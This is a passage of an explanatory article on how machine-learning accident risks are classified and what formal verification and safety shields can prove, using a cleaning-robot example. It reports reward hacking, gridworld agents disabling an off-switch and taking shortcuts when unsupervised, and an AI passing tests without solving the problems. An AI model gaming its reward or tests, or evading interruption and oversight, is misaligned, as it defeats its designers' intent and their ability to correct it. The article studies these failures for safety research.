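# Accident risks in machine learning: how they are classified and which of them formal methods can address

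## What an accident is and what a formal guarantee says

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Formal methods, a branch of computer science, use mathematical proof to establish what a program or circuit will do. Chip makers and software companies have long relied on formal methods for critical components. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to extend them to learned systems, hoping to rule out some of the unintended harm these systems cause. How far that can succeed depends on the kind of harm and on how many assumptions about the world a proof requires.

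### Accidents and misuse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from the poor design of a real AI system. A designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it did harm the designer did not expect. The fault may lie in the objective, the learning process or some other implementation error.

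Under this definition, nobody intends the harm an accident causes. Amodei and colleagues separate accidents from "abuse", in which someone uses a machine learning system to attack people, and from "security", in which an adversary attacks a legitimate system, for instance by fooling a face recogniser. Later classifications make roughly the same distinction. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment, mistakes and structural risks; misalignment and mistakes would count as accidents in the 2016 sense. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

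A misused system may do exactly what its designers specified, whereas in an accident the system does something they did not intend. A proof can rule out that behavior only to the extent that someone has written down what the designers intended.

### The cleaning robot as a mathematical object

Amodei and colleagues illustrate accidents with a fictional robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase to save time, hide a mess from its camera by covering it, throw away somebody's phone, push a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies, or clean the office with harsh methods meant for factories.

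Researchers usually describe such a robot with a Markov decision process. This model consists of states (where the robot, the mop and the furniture are), actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is a number that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect. The policy is now usually a neural network, a function with many numbers that are adjusted during training.

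### System, environment, specification

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, start from the standard form of a verification problem. A verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ that the system must have. In the notation of Seshia (2012), in *Sciduction*, the question is whether

S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

The parallel bars mean that the system and the environment run together, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The verifier returns yes, sometimes with a proof that a separate program can check, or it returns no with a counterexample, which is a run in which the system violates Φ. A formal guarantee is a proof that the modelled system meets its specification in every case the model allows, or with a stated probability.

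For the robot, S is the policy together with the camera and motors, E supplies the transition probabilities, and Φ might be "a wet mop never touches an outlet". The reward shaped the policy during training, but it is not in the formula and the verifier does not use it. The robot can therefore satisfy Φ even if its reward was badly chosen, or violate Φ while scoring very well on that reward.

Seshia and colleagues name five challenges for what they call verified AI: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building computational engines that are fast enough, and designing systems that are correct from the start. The first three concern the inputs to formal verification.

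In traditional verification, S is a C program or a circuit diagram, and the engineer knows it exactly. Anyone with access to a neural network can also read its exact numbers, but those numbers have no structure that a person designed. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, loosely compares a deep network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would write. If the robot goes on learning after delivery, S changes and the old proof no longer applies. Even a network that has stopped learning can differ from its model, because verifiers typically reason at full numerical precision, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits that difference to get wrong results from every sound verifier its authors know of.

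The environment is even harder to model. A device driver meets the rest of the computer through a well-defined interface, so engineers can use a generous model that includes more behaviour than will ever occur. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A generous model then produces many false alarms. The office has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If E allows a passer-by to shove the mop in any direction at any moment, the verifier will find a collision with the outlet that no robot could prevent. If E leaves out shoving, the proof does not cover cases where someone trips over the robot.

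Some approaches assume less about the environment. Seshia and colleagues propose looking for assumptions that are strong enough to imply Φ and simple enough for the system to monitor while running. *ScenicProver* (2025) treats the environment as an opaque function and assumes only that engineers can simulate it. The resulting guarantee is only probabilistic, and the simulator still has to resemble the real world.

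Wing adds a difficulty specific to machine learning. A classical proof covers *all* inputs or *all* runs, but a learned model only has to work on the kind of data the world produces. Its guarantee therefore need not cover every conceivable data distribution, but someone must specify which ones it should cover. Wing points out that the assumptions needed to describe unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model, which would make the argument circular unless there is some independent check.

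The remaining term, Φ, is easy to write in logic for some properties. For example, "at every moment, it is not the case that the mop is wet and touching an outlet" is a safety property, meaning that any violation can be detected from a finite recording of a run. But checking this property requires a way to recognise an outlet, and nobody has a formal definition of "outlet" or "pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole machine instead, such as a minimum distance from any object, and leaving the recogniser without an exact specification. This helps when the harm is a physical event that people can name in advance, but Wing notes that some desirable properties, including transparency and ethics, may not be formalisable at all.

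### A test, a bound and a proof

Take the claim that the robot keeps its wet mop away from outlets. Engineers can support it in three forms:

- **Test result:** in 45 cleaning sessions, the wet mop never touched an outlet.
- **Statistical bound:** with 90% confidence, the chance of a contact in any one session is below 5%.
- **Proof:** in the model E, no session contains a contact, whatever the starting state and whatever the people and furniture do within the limits of the model.

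If the chance of contact in a session is p, the probability that N independent sessions all pass without contact is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for p gives an upper bound on p of 1 − δ^(1/N), with confidence 1 − δ. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates reinforcement-learning policies as black boxes, uses this formula to show that 45 failure-free episodes certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. The same guarantee requires 77 episodes if one fails and 132 if three fail.

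At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to language models. If none of 520 test prompts produces a harmful answer, a tester can conclude only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.57%. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand prompts would still pass a 313-prompt test 73% of the time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion requires about three billion runs without a failure.

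Proof and sampling can be combined. Suppose a proof covers all cases except a region that comes up once in a million runs. To certify an overall failure rate of at most one in a billion, it is then enough to show by sampling that the failure rate inside that region is at most one in a thousand. This takes about 3,000 runs in the region without a failure, or somewhat more with the stricter confidence bounds that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses.

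The proof is not the best of the three in every respect. It covers cases too rare for any test to find, but only if the model E contains them. A test in a real office needs no model, because it takes place among the actual loose carpet and people. The statistical bound holds only if future sessions resemble the tested ones. Some proofs also give a probability, for instance that contact occurs in at most one session in a thousand. That figure follows from the probabilities written into E, whereas the 90% in the statistical bound reflects the risk that the tested sample is misleading.

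### Soundness, completeness and validation

A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Many practical tools give up completeness. Such a tool might calculate a region that contains every position the mop can reach and some that it can't. If the region misses the outlet, the mop can't touch the outlet. If the region overlaps the outlet, the mop may or may not be able to touch it, so the tool returns "unknown". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) surveys sound methods, only some of which are complete.

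For safety, soundness matters more than completeness because a false approval may lead to an accident, whereas an unsettled question causes delay. A verifier based on a sound method can still be unsound if its implementation contains bugs, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out. The benchmark provides networks that have known counterexamples, to catch verifiers that wrongly approve them.

A sound verifier can still prove the wrong thing, because verification only checks a system against its specification. Checking that the specification expresses what people want is a separate task, called validation. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software. In the OSS-Verify project, Anthropic and the company Theorem had an AI agent write machine-checked proofs that programs built from 123 open-source libraries never crash. For specifications, the project reused fuzz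 harnesses, small programs that developers had written to feed random input to a library.

Lim and colleagues construct a library whose harness opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it. OSS-Verify can prove that this harness never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But the reading function has a bug. It limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the length remaining, so a program that twice asks for 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct, but it only shows that a single read is safe, and users needed to know that about any permitted series of reads.

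People who rely on such a proof must still trust the statement of the theorem, the model of the processor and operating system, and the program that checks the proof. Likewise, a correctly proved theorem about the robot's mop and electrical outlets does not cover the case where the robot sets a dripping bucket on an extension lead.

### What researchers study

Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for work from 2020 to mid-2025 for their systematic review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, February 2026). They kept 46 studies from 916 papers and sorted them into eight categories.

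| Family of methods | What it does | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Computes all outputs a network can produce from a bounded set of inputs, exactly or with a safe margin | 12 |
| SMT solving (satisfiability modulo theories) | Translates the network and the property into logical formulas and searches for a violation | 11 |
| Model checking | Explores the states of an abstract model for a path to a violation | 9 |
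| Runtime verification | Monitors a running system for breaches of a formal rule | 7 |
| Integer programming | Turns the network into linear inequalities, some with whole-number variables, and searches for a violating input | 4 |
| Shielding | Blocks or replaces unsafe actions | 1 |
| Control barrier functions | Score each state for safety and admit only actions that keep the score above a threshold | 1 |
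| Risk verification | Bounds the severity of the worst cases from recorded runs, with stated confidence | 1 |

The counts are a rough guide because Newcomb and Ochoa left out papers that do not explicitly mention formal methods or formal verification. They also put each study into a single category, although two of the model-checking studies also use shields. Even so, 27 of the 46 studies use reachability, SMT solving or integer programming, and most of these examine what a network computes without modelling its surroundings, such as a room or a road. Newcomb and Ochoa also report that the networks are small or medium-sized, that nearly all studies apply the proof after training, and that few test their results in real-world settings.

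### Three questions

Seshia had already traced the difficulties of formal verification to modelling, specification and the complexity of the underlying computation. For any proposed guarantee against accidents, we can therefore ask whether anyone can model the environment, whether anyone can write the property down, and whether a computer can find the proof.

The answer to the third question has changed the most. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that formal verification of modern machine learning systems was "often not feasible". Proofs about conventional software were possible but took a great deal of work. According to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and needed about 165,000 lines of proof. Language models now write such proofs, and nobody has to trust the model, because a conventional checker rejects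 any step that does not follow. Donaldson dates the change to the leading models of late 2025.

Donaldson is less sure that AI changes the limits of fully automatic verification. For programs with unbounded memory, most interesting questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. For finite models, the number of states grows very quickly. With ten movable objects that each have a hundred possible positions, the cleaning robot's office already has 10^20 possible arrangements. Seshia and colleagues suggest either finding restricted but realistic classes of problem or accepting methods that are incomplete or unsound.

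Donaldson explains the success of language models by saying that writing a proof is more like programming than brute search. This explanation fits software, which a programmer wrote for reasons that a proof can follow. It may fit a trained network much less well, since nobody designed the network around a reason why the mop stays clear of the outlet, and a proof may have to check the cases one region at a time.

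## How accident risks have been classified

A cleaning robot may break a vase because its reward function did not account for vases, because it was trying a new way to mop, or because it had never encountered a glass vase. A proof that rules out one of these accidents may not rule out the others. Since 2016, researchers have published several classifications of such failures. Some group accidents by the design step that went wrong, others by the safety measure that would have helped or by the information the system had when it caused harm.

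### The 2016 scheme

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process the fault arose. Their scheme has three branches, which together contain five problems.

On one branch, the designer has written down the wrong objective. Harm would follow even if the robot learned perfectly from unlimited data. This can happen through side effects or through reward hacking:

- **Side effects.** The objective covers one task and gives no weight to the rest of the environment, so the robot will accept a large disruption in return for a tiny gain. It knocks over the vase because the direct path is faster. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the office also has sockets to short-circuit and walls to damage, and nobody can list everything.
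- **Reward hacking.** The objective has an easy solution that satisfies its wording and defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. One that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make new ones. A designer might notice that robots which clean more use more bleach, and reward bleach consumption; the robot can then pour bleach down the drain.

Another category, scalable oversight, covers cases where the designer knows the right objective, or at least knows whom to ask, but evaluating it takes too many resources to do often. The cleaning robot should throw out sweet wrappers but put aside mobile phones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object. It has to learn from a few answers and from easily measured signals such as visible dirt, and it may extrapolate badly from them.

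In the last branch, the objective is right, but the robot behaves badly because its beliefs are inaccurate. It has too little data, badly chosen data or a model too simple to capture the facts. Safe exploration is the problem of avoiding harm while the robot learns, such as when it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift occurs when a robot meets conditions unlike those of its training. It may use factory cleaning methods in an office, or wash a dog with soap because it has never seen a pet. Learned systems often remain confident in unfamiliar conditions, so they give people nearby no warning.

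The branches overlap, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledge. If an easy-to-evaluate substitute replaces an objective that is hard to evaluate, it may not account for the vase, and poor oversight then produces a side effect. The substitute may also miss a mess under the rug that a thorough inspection would have found, in which case poor oversight produces reward hacking.

Each problem leaves a different gap in the verification question of whether a system S in an environment E satisfies a property Φ. With side effects, Φ is incomplete because nobody has written down everything that should stay as it was. With reward hacking, the written reward poorly captures what the designer wants, so proving that the robot maximises it would not prove that the robot does what the designer wants. With oversight, people can judge single cases but have no formula to give to a verifier. With safe exploration,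 the property is often easy to state, such as never putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but the robot is exploring because nobody has a full model of E. With distributional shift, there is a model of E, but it describes a different building from the one where the robot works.

### Formal methods in the 2016 paper

Amodei and colleagues discuss formal verification as one defence against reward hacking. In their example, the code that computes an agent's reward contains a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write outside the memory reserved for it. An agent that found the bug could give itself any score. Engineers might prevent this by verifying or testing parts of the system, and by isolating the agent from its reward signal. Amodei and colleagues don't expect these measures to catch every bug, but they suggest that a small, highly reliable "core" agent might keep the rest of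 the agent's behaviour reasonable. Verifying the reward code would not stop the robot that closes its eyes, because in that case the code works as written.

To discuss distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues borrow the idea of a contract from software design. A contract specifies how a component will behave as long as stated assumptions hold. Most learned systems have an unstated and very fragile contract, under which they perform well only if the data they encounter in use have the same distribution as the training data. That condition is hard to check and rarely true. Amodei and colleagues would like systems that work under weaker conditions that are easier to reason about.

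They give a small mathematical example. Suppose that an output y depends on inputs x through

y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, with E[v | x] = 0

Here ⟨w\*, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the inputs and v is noise. The only condition on the noise is that it averages zero for every x. These assumptions are enough to identify the weights w\*. Under this contract, the same weights minimise the squared prediction error even if the distribution of x changes, as long as the relation between inputs and output stays the same. Amodei and colleagues mention two other sources of better contracts. In reachability analysis, the system may pursue performance only while a known cautious policy can still bring it back to a safe region. In model repair, engineers alter a trained model until it has the safety property they want.

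The paper offers less on side effects. It proposes penalties for changing the environment and suggests that a penalty certified as safe on one task may be easier to certify on others.

Amodei and colleagues praised the "impressive and successful" verification of the entire US federal aircraft collision avoidance system. But formal methods research had paid little attention to modern machine learning, where they doubted that verification was feasible. They therefore treated proof as a tool for small, conventional parts of a learning system and as a possible model for thinking about distributional shift.

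### A score hidden from the agent

A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) proposed a simpler division in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They built nine small test environments, each with two scoring rules. The agent receives a reward R but never sees the second score, the performance function R\*, which measures what the designers want. They call a problem one of specification if R and R\* differ, and one of robustness if the two are identical but the agent still does badly.

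Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, on which the agent moves up, down, left or right for up to 100 steps. In most environments, the agent loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per environment. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

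| Environment | Type | The trap | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Specification | A cell on the way to the goal stops the agent half the time; a button disables the interruption | A2C learned to press the button; Rainbow ignored the interruptions |
| Irreversible side effects | Specification | The short path pushes a box to where the agent can't move it back | Both disregarded the box |
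| Absent supervisor | Specification | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Both used the shortcut when the supervisor was away |
| Boat race | Specification | Tiles along the track give points each time the boat enters them in the right direction | Both moved back and forth instead of finishing laps |
| Tomato watering | Specification | A bucket over the agent's head makes every plant look watered | Both used the bucket |
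| Whisky and gold | Robustness | Whisky gives 5 points but makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank it; a version with a different learning rule avoided it |
| Lava world | Robustness | After training, the bridge across the lava shifts by one cell | Both behaved erratically, sometimes running straight at the lava |
| Friend or foe | Robustness | A friend, an enemy or chance decides which of two boxes holds the reward | A2C did almost optimally; Rainbow ended up doing badly against the enemy |
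| Island navigation | Robustness | The agent must stay out of the water, even while learning | Both reached the goal, after entering the water more than 100 times |

In the altered lava world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Leike and colleagues had expected the failures on the specification problems, because neither program has a mechanism for inferring a hidden goal.

They suggest that safety research should give specification failures higher priority than robustness failures. A robustness failure lowers the agent's reward, so an agent that learns better has a reason to overcome it, whereas a specification failure raises the reward, so better learning only makes the agent fail more reliably.

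The boards are so small that all three questions about a proof have easy answers. The environment model is the program that runs the board, and the performance function is already in code. The box environment has at most 10,000 combinations of agent and box position, so a computer could follow a trained policy through every one and establish whether the box ever gets stuck. A verifier given R\* would expose the specification failures in the table, but given only R it would approve many of them. In real applications, as Leike and colleagues point out, R\* exists only implicitly in the behaviour the designer wants, and even the designer has no access to it. For robustness failures, the property is available, but a proof about the training board doesn't apply once the bridge has moved.

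The split fits safe exploration less well. In the island environment, R and R\* are identical, and the rule against entering the water is in a separate function that gives the agent's distance from it. An agent can fall in a hundred times during training and still finish with a policy that scores perfectly on both R and R\*. A specification that captures this harm has to cover the learning period as well as the finished policy.

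Leike and colleagues wanted interpretability research and formal verification to complement tests like theirs, but in 2017 they considered both still undeveloped for deep reinforcement learning.

### Schemes built around defences

Ortega and colleagues added a third category in 2018. *Safe Machine Learning*, the description of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, uses their scheme. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling its activity before and during operation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, groups AI safety problems the same way.

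Assurance differs from specification and robustness because it describes something engineers do. A lack of assurance doesn't make a robot knock over a vase, but it may keep the robot's owners from noticing the risk. Formal verification seems to belong under assurance, but it depends on the other two categories for its inputs. Work on specification has to supply Φ, and work on robustness has to decide which disturbances E should include.

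*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) moves further from a list of accidents. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper. The new paper divides research into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering systems) and systemic safety (reducing the dangers of the setting in which people use them). Distributional shift falls mainly under robustness. For example, a car should ignore a stop sign that is on a shirt, on the side of a bus or held upside down by a traffic officer, but ordinary driving data contain few such cases. Reward hacking and side effects fall under alignment, as "proxy gaming" and "unintended consequences" respectively.

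Hendrycks and colleagues also connect two of the areas. If a neural network computes the reward, an agent that maximises this reward will tend to find inputs on which the network is wrong, as an attacker would. Protecting the network against attack therefore also protects it against reward hacking. Researchers can already prove limited statements about a network's resistance to attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues encourage work on such proofs, called certificates. They also warn against concentrating on tiny changes to an input, which many certificates cover. A malware writer does not need to keep malware similar to a harmless program, and an agent seeking reward is not limited to tiny changes either.

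This scheme puts attackers and unusual events under one heading, so it drops the 2016 distinction between accidents and security. That distinction doesn't matter for some proofs, because a proof that a network behaves correctly on *every* input within a certain range applies whether the input arose by chance or was chosen by an attacker.

Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about the wider use of software methods. Programmers keep large programs manageable by dividing them into parts with limited access to one another and examining each part separately. Trained networks have no such divisions, so an error is hard to locate and a short patch won't remove it.

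*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) organises about 300 papers by the strategies of safety engineering. It separates techniques that make the model inherently safe from those that improve its performance and robustness and those that detect its errors while it runs. Formal methods belong to the first group. For the robot that washes a dog, they would be used to prove that it never applies soap to an animal. To improve its performance, engineers would train it on more pictures of animals, and to detect errors, they would add a monitor that stops it near anything unfamiliar. The office could also tell staff to keep pets away, which would be a procedural safeguard in this taxonomy. The same accident can appear in every category because the categories describe remedies.

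Mohseni and colleagues describe the limits of formal methods as of 2021. Engineers normally write a specification and then build to it, but a learned model takes its task from training examples, and they consider a formal design specification for such a model "generally not feasible". Verification is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. The solvers they describe worked mainly on small networks with few inputs, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, though one method reached networks of 10,000 nodes. They also cite Salay and colleagues' review of car safety standards, which found that about 40% of the software safety methods did not apply to machine learning models.

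### Laboratory and official schemes since 2025

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks mainly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, whereas in a mistake it causes such harm unknowingly. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

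This division splits the older classes. Reward hacking, for example, is misalignment if the system knows that its developer would object, and otherwise a mistake. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias from training. The distinction may help a laboratory choose its defences, but it doesn't affect a proof about behaviour. A proof that a robot never covers a mess with a rug holds whatever the robot knows about its owner's wishes.

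One of DeepMind's four remedies for mistakes is verification, in the form of shields that check the safety of an AI system's actions. The others are more capable systems, staged deployment and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. But DeepMind leaves mistakes outside the paper's main scope, arguing that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. It says it relies mostly on empirical methods because powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and it is unclear whether some approaches that might give stronger and more general theoretical guarantees will be ready by then.

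The International AI Safety Report of 2026 uses a coarser scheme meant for policymakers. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it divides "malfunctions" into reliability challenges and possible loss of control. The first group includes fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and Inside Privacy reports that no combination of current methods eliminates such failures. AI agents may make them worse, because people have less chance to intervene before harm occurs. These categories are of little help in finding a suitable proof, because the broken vase, the discarded phone and the soapy dog would all count as reliability problems, although each needs a different specification or environment model.

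*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, is the official scheme closest to formal methods. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were among the lead writers for a group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. For the development of AI systems, the report follows the classic engineering sequence of specification and validation, design, and verification. Engineers can use proof while building a system, so that it meets its specification by construction (for example, by generating a program together with a proof), or they can verify the system afterwards.

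Reward hacking and side effects belong to the specification stage. In one of the report's cases, an AI system whose task was to write programs wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, then found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. In another, a chatbot learns to flatter because its training rewarded answers that users approved of. Casper and Mindermann stress that small errors in a specification can have unacceptable results even with a single user whose preferences are fixed and clear.

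### The objection from real accidents

Most of these schemes came from thought experiments and laboratory work. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real events. They found the vocabulary useful but argue that it directs attention to the wrong place. In their cases, the technical fault was only part of what went wrong, and often a small part.

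They chose two car crashes to illustrate the problem of safe exploration. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla Model S failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but had come to rely on it and did nothing. Investigators named overreliance on automation as one of the key causes.

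Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. It exposed subscribers' private records, and a class action followed. They argue that the term "side effect" assumes a well-meaning designer who overlooked something, when a company may know about a harm and accept it because it falls on other people. They add that building a model can harm people before anyone uses it, such as the badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

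One example given for scalable oversight is IBM Watson's cancer adviser, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles. It could not keep up with new evidence. When regulators approved a highly effective cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, the guidelines for treating lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme ended before any doctor was confident enough to use the system on real patients.

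Amodei and colleagues can fairly answer part of this criticism. A harm that a company knowingly accepts falls outside their definition of an accident. They list privacy, fairness and policy as separate problems and call research on them urgent. They also say that no general method for avoiding side effects can replace extensive testing and careful thought about how each system might fail. Technical causes also still matter when an accident has other causes. If Uber's software had recognised the woman and braked, she might have survived despite the operator's phone use and the managers' neglect.

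The reply is weaker for the car crashes, where the people responsible for a safety measure did not use it. Suppose engineers had proved that the Uber car never hits anyone as long as the operator responds to danger within two seconds. The environment model E would then assume an attentive operator, so the crash would have happened even if the proof were flawless. Recent work by Casper and Mindermann supports this side of the argument. They judge that established methods such as red-teaming and monitoring could probably have prevented some of the latest AI incidents, and they call for research into why organisations fail to apply them.

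### One crash under three schemes

The Uber crash also shows that an accident can fit more than one category. Raji and Dobbe classify it as unsafe exploration under the 2016 scheme, because the company was testing an unfinished system on public roads to collect data. But if the training data contained few people crossing outside crosswalks, it was also a case of distributional shift.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* would classify the accident as a robustness failure, provided that the car's objective penalised hitting people. Raji and Dobbe see a resemblance to the absent supervisor environment, which illustrates a specification problem. The resemblance is loose, because agents in that environment behave differently when nobody is watching, and nothing suggests that the car did.

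DeepMind's scheme would classify the crash as a mistake, since the car did not recognize that it was about to kill someone. The crash may not count as a structural risk, even though the NTSB made a finding about safety culture and DeepMind names culture among the drivers of such risks. DeepMind limits the term to harms that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented, and an operator who was watching the road might have prevented this one.

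The choice of category affects what engineers would try to prove. An engineer who sees the problem as distributional shift might want a guarantee that the software recognises pedestrians in unusual places, but there is no formal definition of a pedestrian. One who sees it as unsafe exploration might settle for a simpler rule that the car must brake throughout testing whenever any object is within its stopping distance. That rule can be stated without defining a pedestrian, although a proof of it would still have to assume that the sensors detect the object and that the brakes work.

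## Safe exploration: blocking dangerous actions during learning

A robot that learns by trial and error will sooner or later try most of the movements its body allows, but engineers can often list the most dangerous ones before training begins. Many of the dangers of this kind of learning can be foreseen and involve familiar physics. For example, engineers know in advance that a test car could hit something, so they can require it to brake for any object within its stopping distance.

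A robot that loses points for accidents usually learns about the penalty by having an accident. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods that adjust the penalty during training often work well in practice but can't guarantee safety throughout the process.

To avoid even the first accident, designers have to supply knowledge that the robot hasn't gathered itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) supply it through a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that are unsafe according to a model.

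### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in four steps:

1. **Write down the property.** They use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The rule that keeps the wet mop away from outlets becomes G ¬(wet ∧ outlet), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows a run step by step and enters an error state if the run breaks the rule.
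2. **Build an abstract model of the environment.** This model, called an abstraction, has finitely many states and no rewards or probabilities. It may include events that never happen in reality, but it must not leave out any that can.
3. **Compute the states from which safety can be kept.** The computer treats the problem as a game in which the robot chooses actions and an imaginary opponent chooses among the events the abstraction allows. It starts with all states that don't break the rule, removes those from which the opponent can force the robot out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. From every state that remains, the robot can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does. These states form the winning region.
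4. **Block the other actions.** At each step, the shield permits only actions that keep the robot in the winning region.

The third step makes the shield account for the later consequences of an action. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. One to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A learner tries to heat the water with as little energy as possible, and the tank must never overflow or run dry.

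The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. An alarm at 99 litres would come too late, because the valve might have to stay open for another two seconds.

A shield placed before the learner limits it to a list of safe actions, while one placed after the learner replaces any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one. The second arrangement also works with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. During training, however, if the learner receives the reward for the replacement action, nothing discourages it from proposing the unsafe one again. Removing the shield after training could then cause the accidents it had prevented. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy even if the learner receives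 a penalty for each unsafe proposal, so the shield has to stay in place.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, that the abstraction covers everything this process can do, and that the robot starts in the winning region. Under these assumptions, every run satisfies the property during and after training, and the shield always leaves the robot at least one action.

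The proof is by induction. From each state in the winning region, at least one action keeps the robot inside the region, whatever event follows. The shield permits only such actions, so a robot that is in the region now will still be there at the next step. A robot that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, and never breaks the rule, because no state in the region does.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, no later choices could rule out a violation once the action was taken. Because that environment may not be the real one, a cruder abstraction makes the shield more restrictive, but not less safe.

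The proof barely depends on the learner, which can be a neural network of any size, at any stage of training, and does not need to be verified. This removes much of the computational difficulty, because the amount of computation depends on the property and the abstraction. The usual convergence results for learning additionally require that the learner can observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment.

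Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in several simulations. In one, a car learned to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and the shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. It prevented every violation without changing the learner's performance.

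In two small grid worlds, shielded learners again avoided all violations and tended to learn faster, partly because they learned about more than one action from each correction. An unshielded learner given a large penalty for unsafe actions did less well and never reached the top score. These results show that safety need not reduce reward, at least when the researchers have an accurate model, as they did here because the abstraction was exact.

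### Risk per action and risk per run

This kind of shield ignores probabilities and treats every event that the abstraction allows the same, however unlikely, which can be too strict. Suppose that at the top of a staircase, mopping makes the cleaning robot fall with probability 0.1, and backing away makes it fall with probability 0.01. Both actions are risky, so the top of the stairs lies outside the winning region, and the shield has to keep the robot away from it. Anyone who wants the landing cleaned has to accept some risk.

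An engineer might permit any action whose chance of causing a fall is at most 0.05. This limit blocks mopping and allows backing away. But suppose the robot visits the landing a hundred times and backs away each time. The probability of at least one fall is

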